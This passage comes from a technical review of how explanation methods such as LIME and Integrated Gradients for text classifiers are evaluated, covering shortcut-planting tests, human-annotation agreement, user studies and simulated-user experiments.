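Their work also shows two ways a test can be wrong about what a classifier relies on. First, the classifier can rely on a word's absence. If only positive reviews contain a planted word, the classifier can call a review negative because the word is missing, and LIME cannot score a missing word. The shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues mostly avoid this, because a text without a planted token is an ordinary review that could belong to either class. Second, the classifier may not need the planted signal. An earlier study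 had paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and assumed that a classifier that could succeed on the backgrounds alone must be relying on them. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the same data and found that it could succeed on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone or on both together.

Bastings and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real classifier, by training a similar classifier that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights that feature. Because their results changed so much with the network and the baseline, the test should use the same architecture and settings as the real explanation.

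### Joining sentences of different classes

Planting a shortcut requires training a new classifier, but *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) tests explanations of existing classifiers by changing only the input. It joins sentences from different classes, half of them from a target class, into one text with a separator token between sentences. Scores in favour of the target class should appear in its own sentences, and scores against it in the others.

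TextFocus is the share of the total absolute score that comes from positive scores in sentences of the target class and negative scores in the other sentences. Suppose a text consists of one positive and one negative sentence of equal length, and the target class is "positive". If the words of the positive sentence have scores of +0.6 and −0.1, and those of the negative sentence have −0.5 and +0.2, TextFocus is (0.6 + 0.5) / 1.4 = 0.79. For sentences of different lengths, the measure divides each sentence's scores by its number of tokens. Scores unrelated to the classes would give about 0.5.

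The researchers used three DistilBERT classifiers, one each for SST-2, IMDB and a set of tweets that each express one of six emotions. Their baseline for Integrated Gradients was the unknown-word token, which performed best in their preliminary comparison.

| Dataset | Sentences or reviews per text | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4 | 0.918 | 0.902 |
| Emotion | 4 | 0.943 | 0.845 |
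| IMDB | 2 | 0.830 | 0.852 |

The other four methods, including the plain gradient and gradient × input, got about 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient over the embedding's dimensions, and that version also failed the planted-shortcut test. The version of the gradient that did best on BERT in that test has no negative scores. It would get about 0.5 on TextFocus whenever its average score was the same in each sentence, even if it ranked the words within every sentence perfectly.

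Giving a DistilBERT classifier random weights lowered the average for Integrated Gradients on SST-2 from 0.91 to 0.51, so the high results depend on what the classifier has learned.

TextFocus assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the sentences of that class. A favourable review that criticises the acting breaks this assumption. To limit the problem, the researchers used only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. The test can still work when the classifier recognises positive sentences by some irrelevant word, because that word will usually be in the positive sentence. However, the test doesn't check how scores are distributed within a sentence, so a method that put each sentence's entire score on its first word could get a perfect result.

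The joined texts differ from the single sentences or reviews the classifiers were trained on. To see whether this distorted the scores, the researchers repeated one sentence several times in the same text. Integrated Gradients ranked the words in much the same order in each copy, so a sentence's position had little effect on the ranking. But the test doesn't show that the classifier handles four contradictory sentences together as it would handle each alone.

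### Preferences in data without a signal

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, take the opposite approach and train classifiers on data with no pattern to learn. Each text has 20 tokens in random order and a random label. One dataset mixes "table", "the" and full stops, one consists of commas and full stops, and one contains 20 different punctuation marks. The classifiers perform at chance level, as expected. If a method still gives its highest score to the first token or to full stops much more often than expected by chance, then the method, the classifier or both have a bias that the data can't explain.

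The researchers trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind, with ten random seeds each. They measured how far the top-scored tokens were from an even spread over positions or words, using a distance that runs from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The study includes Integrated Gradients both with and without multiplication by the input. The version with it is closer to the standard formula. Averaged over the three datasets, the distances were:

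| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients without × input | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The gradient had by far the strongest biases. On the commas and full stops, for example, the token it scored highest in ModernBERT was usually at the start of the text. The deletion measures did not reveal this, since sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method.

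The source of these preferences is harder to identify. Random labels make position useless for predicting the label, but the trained network may still use it. If the network's output happens to depend slightly on the first token, a faithful method has to show that. Some of the preferences must come from the methods, because different methods gave different results for the same network. These classifiers' outputs also barely changed when tokens were removed, so picking the top-scored token meant picking the largest of 20 tiny effects. A method that does badly here could still do well when there is a strong signal.

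Kamp and colleagues also found that the methods that differed most from the rest usually had the strongest preferences. They cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. The pattern is partly a matter of arithmetic, because if most methods spread their top scores fairly evenly, the method furthest from an even spread will also differ most from the others.

A second experiment used real text with a strong signal. The classifiers had to recognise statements about causes, and each input consisted of three causal or three non-causal sentences. Every group of three appeared in all six possible orders, so if the same sentence always decided the prediction, the top-scored word would be in each position a third of the time. For the causal texts with ModernBERT, LIME's top-scored words were spread almost perfectly evenly, with a distance of 0.01. With BERT, the methods'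 top-scored words were more often in the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. This test assumes that the classifier gives every position equal weight, but BERT may well give more weight to the end of a text.

LIME's top words for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "increases" and "influence", while Integrated Gradients' top words for ModernBERT included punctuation and topic words such as "temperature" and "regime". ModernBERT may have learned that certain topics tend to come with causal statements, so the second list could reflect what the model uses even though it looks worse to a reader.

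### Comparing scores with words that people marked

In the most familiar of these tests, annotators mark the words that justify a label, and researchers measure how well an explanation matches the marks. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the overlap score that Zafar and colleagues used for retrained classifiers. Another is average precision, which takes the ranking of the words into account. Suppose people marked "gripping" and "superb", and a method ranks "gripping" first, "film" second and "superb" third. Precision is the share of words so far that people marked, which is 1 at "gripping" and 2/3 at "superb". Average precision is the mean of these two values, about 0.83.

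Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, use a stricter version that divides by the number of words listed instead of the number marked. In the example this gives 0.56, and only a list made up entirely of marked words can reach 1. Three machine-learning experts marked words in 100 IMDB reviews and 100 tweets. The researchers explained five classifiers, from TinyBERT with 14.5 million parameters to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge.

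| Classifier | IMDB: LIME | Integrated Gradients | Tweets: LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| BERT-base | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| BERT-large | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| XLM-R large | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

LIME matched the experts far better than Integrated Gradients on every classifier. It also beat SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation in every case except tweets with BERT-base, where both did better. Mersha and colleagues don't report which baseline they used for Integrated Gradients, so a poor choice could account for some of the gap. They also don't report how well the three experts agreed with one another. A result of 0.97 means that the experts had marked almost every word LIME listed, which is remarkable because annotators often choose different words in this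 task.

For both methods, agreement was higher on the three largest classifiers than on BERT-base. Larger classifiers may rely more on the words that people consider relevant. But a 2024 study by Heyen and colleagues tested LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3 and found that its explanations did not become more plausible as the model grew.

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, found much lower agreement and a different order. They trained BERT to recognise short statements that express gender stereotypes and had three crowd workers mark the decisive words in each of 1,371 statements. All three agreed on words in only 540 statements. LIME had a Jaccard similarity of 32% with the words that at least two workers had marked, and Integrated Gradients had about 37%. Against the words that all three had marked, the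 four methods scored between 12% and 26%.

These figures depend on how many words count as highlighted. For each method, the researchers chose the score threshold that gave the best match with the human marks. At those thresholds, SHAP, attention and Integrated Gradients had similarities of 93% to 96% with one another, far higher than other studies have found between methods. This is probably because most of the words in these short statements scored above the thresholds. If a method highlights every word, its Jaccard similarity with the human marks equals the share of words that people marked, so a result of 37% may reflect the number of words highlighted more than the quality of the scores. Jeyaraj and Delany report that people marked fewer words than any of the methods selected.

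No method consistently comes first across studies. LIME agreed best with people in most of the tests by Mersha and colleagues but worst in the main comparison by Jeyaraj and Delany. SHAP came first in the film-review comparison by Dhaini and colleagues.

### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

If a review contains both "a superb film" and the made-up token for "negative", a BERT classifier with that planted shortcut labels the review negative because of the token. A person asked to mark the sentiment words would mark "superb" and ignore the token. A faithful explanation ranks the token first and so has no overlap with the person's marks. An explanation that ranks "superb" first matches the marks perfectly but is wrong about the classifier. The beer reviews are an even clearer case, since no annotator would mark "a" and "the" as reasons for liking a beer.

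*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same error for images, where people may trust a method because it highlights the object they would look at. Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. The classifier may rely on the wrong words, the method may fail to identify the right words that the classifier used, or the annotators may have stopped marking once they had enough to justify the label.

Human marks are the right standard when highlights are meant only to help people find relevant words, not to judge the classifier. Bastings and colleagues give text annotation as an example. A moderator who has to mark the abusive passages in thousands of comments can work faster if software highlights the likely ones. The highlights should cover as many abusive passages and as little harmless text as possible, and comparing them with other moderators' marks measures this directly. They are equally useful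 to the moderator whether or not the classifier used the highlighted words.

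## Experiments with human users

The most direct way to test whether word scores are useful is to give people a task and compare how well they do it with and without the scores. Researchers have asked people to choose between two classifiers, repair a bad one, predict a classifier's output, edit a text to change that output, and make decisions with a classifier's advice. A method that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another. The comparison group matters because people can sometimes do well without any explanation.

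### Choosing a classifier and repairing one

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with human users in the paper that introduced it. They reused the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism to train two support vector machines, one on the original posts and the other on a version from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. To test how well the two classifiers worked outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

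| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier that did better on the newsgroup test was the worse of the two. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning had to choose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They looked at six posts, with up to six important words from each classifier shown side by side. The experiment had four conditions, with 100 people in each, which combined two sources of words with two ways of choosing posts. The words came either from LIME or from a greedy procedure that removes the most influential words one after another. The posts were chosen either at random or by a method called submodular pick.

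Submodular pick selects a few texts to cover as many important words as possible. It first computes each word's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute LIME scores over all the texts. It then adds one text at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Once the selection includes a post with "Posting" and "Host", another post with the same top words adds little, so the method favors a different kind of post. The selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of texts.

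Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did much better with submodular pick than with random posts, and better with LIME than with the greedy procedure. But every condition included highlighted words, so the experiment doesn't show how much LIME or the greedy procedure added to what people could have worked out from the posts and predictions alone.

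Participants could also have chosen correctly by preferring the classifier with the more sensible-looking words, because the worse one relied on words like "Posting". This strategy would have failed if the worse classifier had relied on a shortcut that looked reasonable.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw ten words from LIME for each of ten posts and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained it without those words. Ten people in the first round produced ten new classifiers. In the second round, five people worked on each of these, which gave 50, and a third round gave 250. Average accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants did not know those pages existed.

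A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce a much better classifier in about 11 minutes. People removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds when submodular pick chose the posts, compared with 157 when the posts were random, and submodular pick also led to better classifiers. This experiment had no control either. People might also have removed words like "Posting" if they had seen only a list of the most common words in the posts.

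The third experiment compared answers with and without explanations, but it used photographs rather than text. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there was not. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's highlights on the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the pictures a second time may explain part of the change, but probably not most of it.

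Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, used a different kind of control: random words and random phrases in place of an explanation. They compared these with LIME and six other methods, which did not include Integrated Gradients. The classifiers were CNNs trained on Amazon reviews and on abstracts of scientific articles. There were three tasks:

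- Choose the more reasonable of two classifiers from the words each of them highlights. One had an F1 score of 0.90 on the reviews and the other 0.81, because the second had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight. Both gave the text the same label, so only the highlights could tell them apart.
- Guess the class of a text from its top-scored words, without seeing the rest. The classifier was confident about these texts, and participants earned points for the method by guessing what the classifier had predicted, even if the prediction was wrong.
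- Guess the true class of a text that the classifier was unsure about. Participants saw the predicted probabilities and the words for and against the prediction, but not the text.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave a method 1 point for a user's confident correct answer and 0.5 for a hesitant one, and subtracted the same amounts for wrong answers. They conclude that the methods have different strengths and suit different purposes.

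Random words are a hard control to beat in the second task, because people may be able to guess the label of an enthusiastic review from a few of its words. But the task mostly measures plausibility, since people who saw "superb" would guess "positive" whether or not the classifier had used that word.

### Predicting what the model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new texts. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, with a different method and dataset each time, for 39 tests in all. The text classifier was a BiLSTM that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 81% accuracy. A second neural network used tabular data, such as a person's age and occupation, to predict whether they earned more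 than $50,000 a year.

In the main test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal also ran a "counterfactual" test, in which participants saw a text and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for a version with some words changed. They answered once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it.

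The design includes four controls, which no earlier study had combined:

- The explained examples are separate from the test cases. LIME's output includes an estimate of the predicted probability, so an explanation of the test case itself would give away the answer.
- Participants also make predictions before they see any explanations. Without this baseline, a score of 65% could mean that the explanations helped or that the task was easy.
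- The model is right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half. On ordinary film reviews, someone who always gave the true label would predict this model correctly 81% of the time without knowing anything about it. In the balanced test, that strategy gets 50%.
- Participants have to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations rarely applied would look good because people would answer only the cases it covered.

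Before seeing the explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the model's outputs on text and 70.7% on tabular data. The table shows the change afterwards in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals and both kinds of test combined. Anchor gives a rule that is usually enough to determine the prediction, Prototype shows a similar training example, and Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. Composite combines these three methods with LIME.

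| Explanation | Text | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME on tabular data had a statistically significant effect. Hase and Bansal did not test Integrated Gradients.

The first row doesn't prove that LIME fails to help with text. Its interval runs from a loss of about 8.6 points to a gain of about 10.6, so the true effect could be almost as large as the one measured on tabular data. The interval is this wide because 39 tests spread over ten combinations of method and data leave only a few people for each. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason. The difference between the text and tabular estimates is 10.3 points, with an interval of about ±13 if they are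 independent, so the results don't establish that LIME works better on tabular data either.

There is also some reason to doubt the positive result. Its p-value of 0.014 is the lowest from ten comparisons. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a p-value this low about 13% of the time. Practice may also have contributed, because participants studied the same examples twice and no group studied them a second time without explanations.

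One of the counterfactual examples shows how an explanation can fail to help. The model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. It classified the sentence as negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words, but their scores were below 0.04 in absolute value, compared with a constant of 0.91. A reader would conclude that changing these words could not flip the prediction. Hase and Bansal say LIME failed to identify the words that mattered. But LIME may have correctly estimated the effect of deleting these words, which tells a reader little about the effect of replacing "human" with "devoid".

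### What people's ratings are worth

Hase and Bansal tested what people could do with explanations and also asked them to rate each one from 1 to 7 according to whether it showed why the system had "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating on text (4.78) and on tabular data (5.36), although its measured benefit on text was close to zero.

They also checked whether people answered the counterfactual questions more accurately when they had rated the explanation higher, and found no evidence that they did. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This interval doesn't rule out a modest relationship, but the ratings alone would not have been good grounds for calling LIME useful on text.

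The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Simons, 2023) relied only on ratings and rankings from 19 students and IT employees, who were shown explanations of a BERT-based fact-checking model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Integrated Gradients had higher median ratings than LIME and Kernel SHAP for being understandable, giving insight and making people willing to rely on the model. When participants ranked the three methods, Integrated Gradients came first for three of the five claims but got the most votes for last place for the other two.

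The comparison was unequal. LIME and Kernel SHAP used only 300 altered copies of each passage, which Simons suggests was too few for the longer ones. The fact-checker also works in two stages, and the first selects the most relevant words in the passage. Simons applied Integrated Gradients only to the second stage, so the method received only those words. That alone could have made the Integrated Gradients highlights look more convincing.

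### Editing a text to change the prediction

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested LIME and Integrated Gradients on BERT and added a task in which participants edited a review until the model's prediction changed. This may be easier than predicting the output, because people may have noticed a few words that push the prediction one way even if they don't know how all the words in a review combine.

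A BERT model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 89.8% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few firm opinions of their own to confuse with the model's predictions. The 173 crowdworkers were split into seven groups of about 25. For each review, they first guessed the model's prediction and then had three minutes to edit the text. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not change what the review said about the stay, for example by adding a complaint about the staff.

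Participants in every group, including the control, saw the model's new prediction and confidence after each edit. This makes the control hard to beat, because people without highlights could still learn about the model by trying edits. The groups with explanations also saw highlights, which updated as they typed, on the 20 training reviews but not on the 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that people would not have to remember everything until the end, which participants in Hase and Bansal's study had found difficult.

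| Explanation of BERT | Predictions guessed correctly | Flipped by editing, training reviews | Flipped by editing, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Weights of a linear imitation and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

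No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of BERT's predictions. The control group's 57.1% accuracy may not reflect any understanding of BERT. Someone who ignored BERT and judged whether each review was fake with 60% accuracy would match BERT's prediction about 58% of the time if their errors were independent of BERT's.

Integrated Gradients helped people edit reviews while the highlights were visible. After adjusting for differences between groups of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate that it raised the share of flipped predictions by 8.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 16.9. On the test reviews, without highlights, the gain was 1.2 points, with an interval from −6.7 to 9.1, so there is no good evidence that people learned anything they could apply to new reviews. LIME showed no clear benefit in either phase, but the intervals are again too wide to exclude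 a moderate one.

LIME did poorly even though participants used its explanations. The top fifth of the words by LIME score received 67% of the first substitutions, compared with 51% for Integrated Gradients and about 20% expected by chance. But edits to LIME's top words did less to lower BERT's confidence, which is surprising because LIME measures the effect of deleting words. One possible reason is that participants often replaced words, and LIME does not measure the effect of replacement. The study did not test this explanation.

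The best results came from a much simpler explanation, based on a linear classifier trained to imitate BERT. Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 more hotel reviews, had BERT label them, and trained the classifier on those labels. It agreed with BERT on 88% of the new reviews. One group saw highlights based on the classifier's weights, and another also saw a list of its 20 strongest words for each class. On test reviews, where participants could see neither the highlights nor the list, the second group flipped 31.6% of the predictions. The estimated gain over the control was 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6).

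Unlike highlights, the list describes the model's behaviour across all reviews, so people can apply it to a new one. It also suggests words to add, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients score only words already in the text. Of the insertions participants made in test reviews, 18% contained words from the list. But the list didn't help them guess BERT's predictions, so knowing some words that push a model towards "fake" is evidently not enough to predict its decision about a whole review.

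Another two groups worked with a logistic regression classifier, whose word weights are an exact explanation. Seeing the weights raised the share of flipped predictions from 8.2% to 36.7% in training, but only from 15.0% to 16.0% in the test phase, and guesses hardly improved. Arora and colleagues also found that, in the test phase, edits by the group that had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the other group's edits. They describe this difference as significant at the 5% level in the text, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level and gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The weaker claim is safer because the interval includes zero.

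Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a simple model helped people little once they could no longer see it, so a poor result for LIME or Integrated Gradients in such a test doesn't show that their scores were unfaithful. An earlier study that Arora and colleagues cite similarly found that people could predict a linear model's house price estimates when it used two features, but not when it used eight.

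### How people read the highlights

All these experiments assume that people understand from the highlights what the scores mean. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption separately in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with every word on a red background of varying intensity, and asked them to rate how important one of the words had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. There was no model, and the intensities were random. A reader who relied only on the colours would give the same rating to any two words with the same shade of red.

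Colour intensity had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But longer words also received higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they cover a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

People's own opinions also affected the ratings. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral words of the same colour. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important. This is a problem for anyone using explanations to look for shortcuts. If a classifier relies on full stops, a faithful explanation will highlight them, but some readers will discount the evidence because it seems unreasonable.

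Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new participants and real Integrated Gradients scores for a sentiment classifier. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, but a word's own sentiment had a significant effect only in the first.

The third study also compared ways of displaying the scores. A bar chart above the words removed the effect of length, since every word gets a bar of the same width. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted distortions stopped the upward drift over time, but word length still distorted people's judgements in a different way. Neither display removed most of the other effects. The studies measured only how important people thought a word was, so they don't show how much these distortions would affect a practical decision.

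Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that how important a word seems to readers also depends on how its neighbours are highlighted, and that the effect differs by which side the neighbour is on. They question whether explanations should keep showing scores for single words. For example, LIME or Integrated Gradients may give "good" in "not good" a score close to zero, but a reader who sees it beside a strongly highlighted "not" may still think it is important.

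### Following bad advice

In many proposed uses, a person makes the final decision and the model only advises. An explanation should help the person accept good advice and reject bad advice. Several earlier studies had found that people made more accurate decisions with explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the model in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model's help 75%, and the model alone 87%.

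When the model is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their decisions. If their errors and the model's are independent, the model is right in about 86% of the cases where they disagree. When a person and a model are equally accurate, the model is right in only half of their disagreements, so persuasion alone doesn't help, and the person has to recognise which advice to reject.

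Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, of whom about 100 completed each condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law school admission test. For the reviews, the model was RoBERTa, which was right 84% of the time, and LIME supplied the highlights. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision and an extra one only if their accuracy exceeded 90%, so they could not earn the extra bonus by always following the model.

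One control group worked alone and was 82% accurate on the beer reviews. Another saw the model's recommendation and confidence but no explanation, and reached 89%, which was better than either the people or the model alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted class gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The highlights made no significant difference on the book reviews either.

Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and on the law school questions, for which the researchers wrote explanations in ordinary sentences. If a model is right 84% of the time, a loss of 5.25 percentage points in people's accuracy on its mistakes cancels a gain of 1 point on its correct predictions. People who see explanations can therefore have the same overall accuracy as people who don't, while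 catching fewer of the model's errors.

The book reviews were an exception, because when the model was wrong there, people who saw LIME's highlights were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to trust it less. The risk of over-reliance therefore depends on the task, and the paper's general statement that explanations made people accept advice "regardless of its correctness" is too strong for this dataset.

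One of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for each class by hand, but people did no better with these phrases than with LIME's words in the same kind of display. Showing the evidence for both classes instead of only the predicted one did not significantly change overall accuracy either. The researchers also tried an adaptive display, which added the evidence for the other class only when the model's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the model less often in those uncertain cases, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues point out that people who doubt the model still have to find the right answer themselves.

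## Tests with simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and most of those on text were too small to detect a moderate benefit. A program that simulates the user can process thousands of examples, and researchers can rerun the test whenever they change a setting. For *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) hired ten people at $320 a week each, who covered 1,848 prediction questions in a total of 400 hours. Their automated evaluation, with 18,000 test questions, took about a day. But a program may not use an explanation as a person would, so each of these tests needs some evidence that its results also hold for people.

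### Scripted users

The simplest simulated user is a script that follows fixed rules. Before testing LIME on people, Ribeiro and colleagues used such scripts with 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews to test whether explanations could show a user which predictions not to trust.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, randomly marked 25% of the features as untrustworthy and assumed the user knew that these words should not affect the decision. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when the classifier was rerun on the review without the marked words. The simulated user could not run the classifier, so it subtracted the marked words' scores from the output of LIME's linear surrogate and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's prediction changed.

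Suppose the user distrusts "not" in "not good". Deleting it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.9, so the prediction is untrustworthy. Without "not", the equal-weight surrogate gives 0.725 and the surrogate that ignores the empty text gives 0.9, so the script reaches the right decision with either. If the user distrusts "good" instead, both surrogates correctly keep the prediction at "negative". They disagree about the sign of the score for "good", but this doesn't affect the decision because the script only checks which side of 0.5 the probability falls on.

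The researchers compared LIME with three other methods on four kinds of classifier, including random forests of 1,000 trees. LIME had the highest F1 score for identifying trustworthy predictions in every case, and the differences were significant at the 1% level. However, the random and greedy methods were at a disadvantage. They give no scores to subtract, so the script distrusted a prediction if their list contained any marked word. With a quarter of the words marked, a random list of ten has only about a 6% chance of containing none, so the script distrusted almost every prediction when it used the random method. The third method, Parzen, approximates the whole classifier with one smooth function and uses that function's gradient to score words. The script subtracted these scores as it did LIME's, so this comparison was fairer.

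A second script chose between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a forest could learn to rely on it. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews of each class, so it had no predictive value. The researchers then trained pairs of forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points.

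The script received explanations of some reviews, marked every artificial feature in them, and chose the forest with fewer validation predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, it chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. LIME worked best with submodular pick, particularly when the script received only a few reviews.

Both scripts assume that users read the scores correctly. They recognise every bad feature they see and subtract without error, whereas people in the study by Schuff and colleagues judged importance partly by word length. The results show that LIME's scores contain enough information for these decisions, but not that a person would extract it.

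### Students that imitate a classifier

A simulated user can also learn from explanations instead of following rules. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the classifier the teacher and train a second model, the student, to imitate it. The student learns from texts labelled with the teacher's predictions, not with the correct answers. Its simulation accuracy is the share of new texts on which it agrees with the teacher, and the value of an explanation method is

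(simulation accuracy after training with explanations) − (simulation accuracy after training without them).

The student gets no explanations for the test texts. Otherwise a method could highlight the first word whenever the teacher predicted "positive" and the second whenever it predicted "negative". A student would soon learn this code and get a perfect score without learning anything about the teacher.

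The teacher was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDB reviews, and each explanation highlighted the top-scored 10% of the tokens. Pruthi and colleagues used the highlights in two ways. Attention training penalises the student when its attention weights differ from the highlights, and multitask training requires the student to predict the highlighted words as well as the label. The table gives the simulation accuracy and number of training reviews for some of the students.

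| Highlights in training | BERT, attention training (2,000) | BERT, multitask (8,000) | BiLSTM, multitask (4,000) | BiLSTM with attention, attention training (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 82.2 |
| Code for the label | 88.3 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 72.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 83.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 85.5 |
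| Attention weights | 95.2 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 84.6 |

Attention weights and Integrated Gradients did best overall. LIME hardly helped the BERT students but gave the BiLSTMs a modest gain. Attention weights also did well with the plain BiLSTM, which has no attention mechanism, so any unfair advantage from attention training does not fully explain their results.

In the BiLSTM multitask results, comparing each method with no highlights exaggerates its value. Integrated Gradients raised accuracy by 7.7 points over no highlights, but random words raised it by 4.7, so any second task may have helped this student. The code for the label did even better, although the paper states that such trivial explanations do not beat the control. Compared with random words, which are the better baseline here, Integrated Gradients raised accuracy by 3.0 points and LIME raised it by 1.3.

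A student that judged every review correctly would agree with the teacher about 93.5% of the time. Highlights that draw attention to sentiment words could therefore help even if the teacher used other words. With attention weights, the BERT students agreed with the teacher often enough above 93.5% that they must have reproduced some of its mistakes. With Integrated Gradients and 2,000 reviews, the student reached only 93.6%.

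LIME also used very few altered copies of each text, only twice as many as the text had tokens. That is fewer than 500 for a typical IMDB review, while Burger and colleagues found that explanations of reviews kept changing noticeably with fewer than about 4,000. Sampling noise is probably not the whole reason for LIME's poor result, because the same explanations that barely helped the BERT students did best on the deletion tests, which measure how much removing the chosen words affects the teacher. Their comprehensiveness was 0.32, compared with 0.17 for Integrated Gradients and 0.28 for attention weights.

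The ranking of explanation methods also depended on the student. Across all pairs of student types and training methods, Kendall's τ between the rankings averaged 0.52, so on average about three quarters of the pairs of explanation methods came in the same order in both rankings. Pruthi and colleagues advise averaging over several different students.

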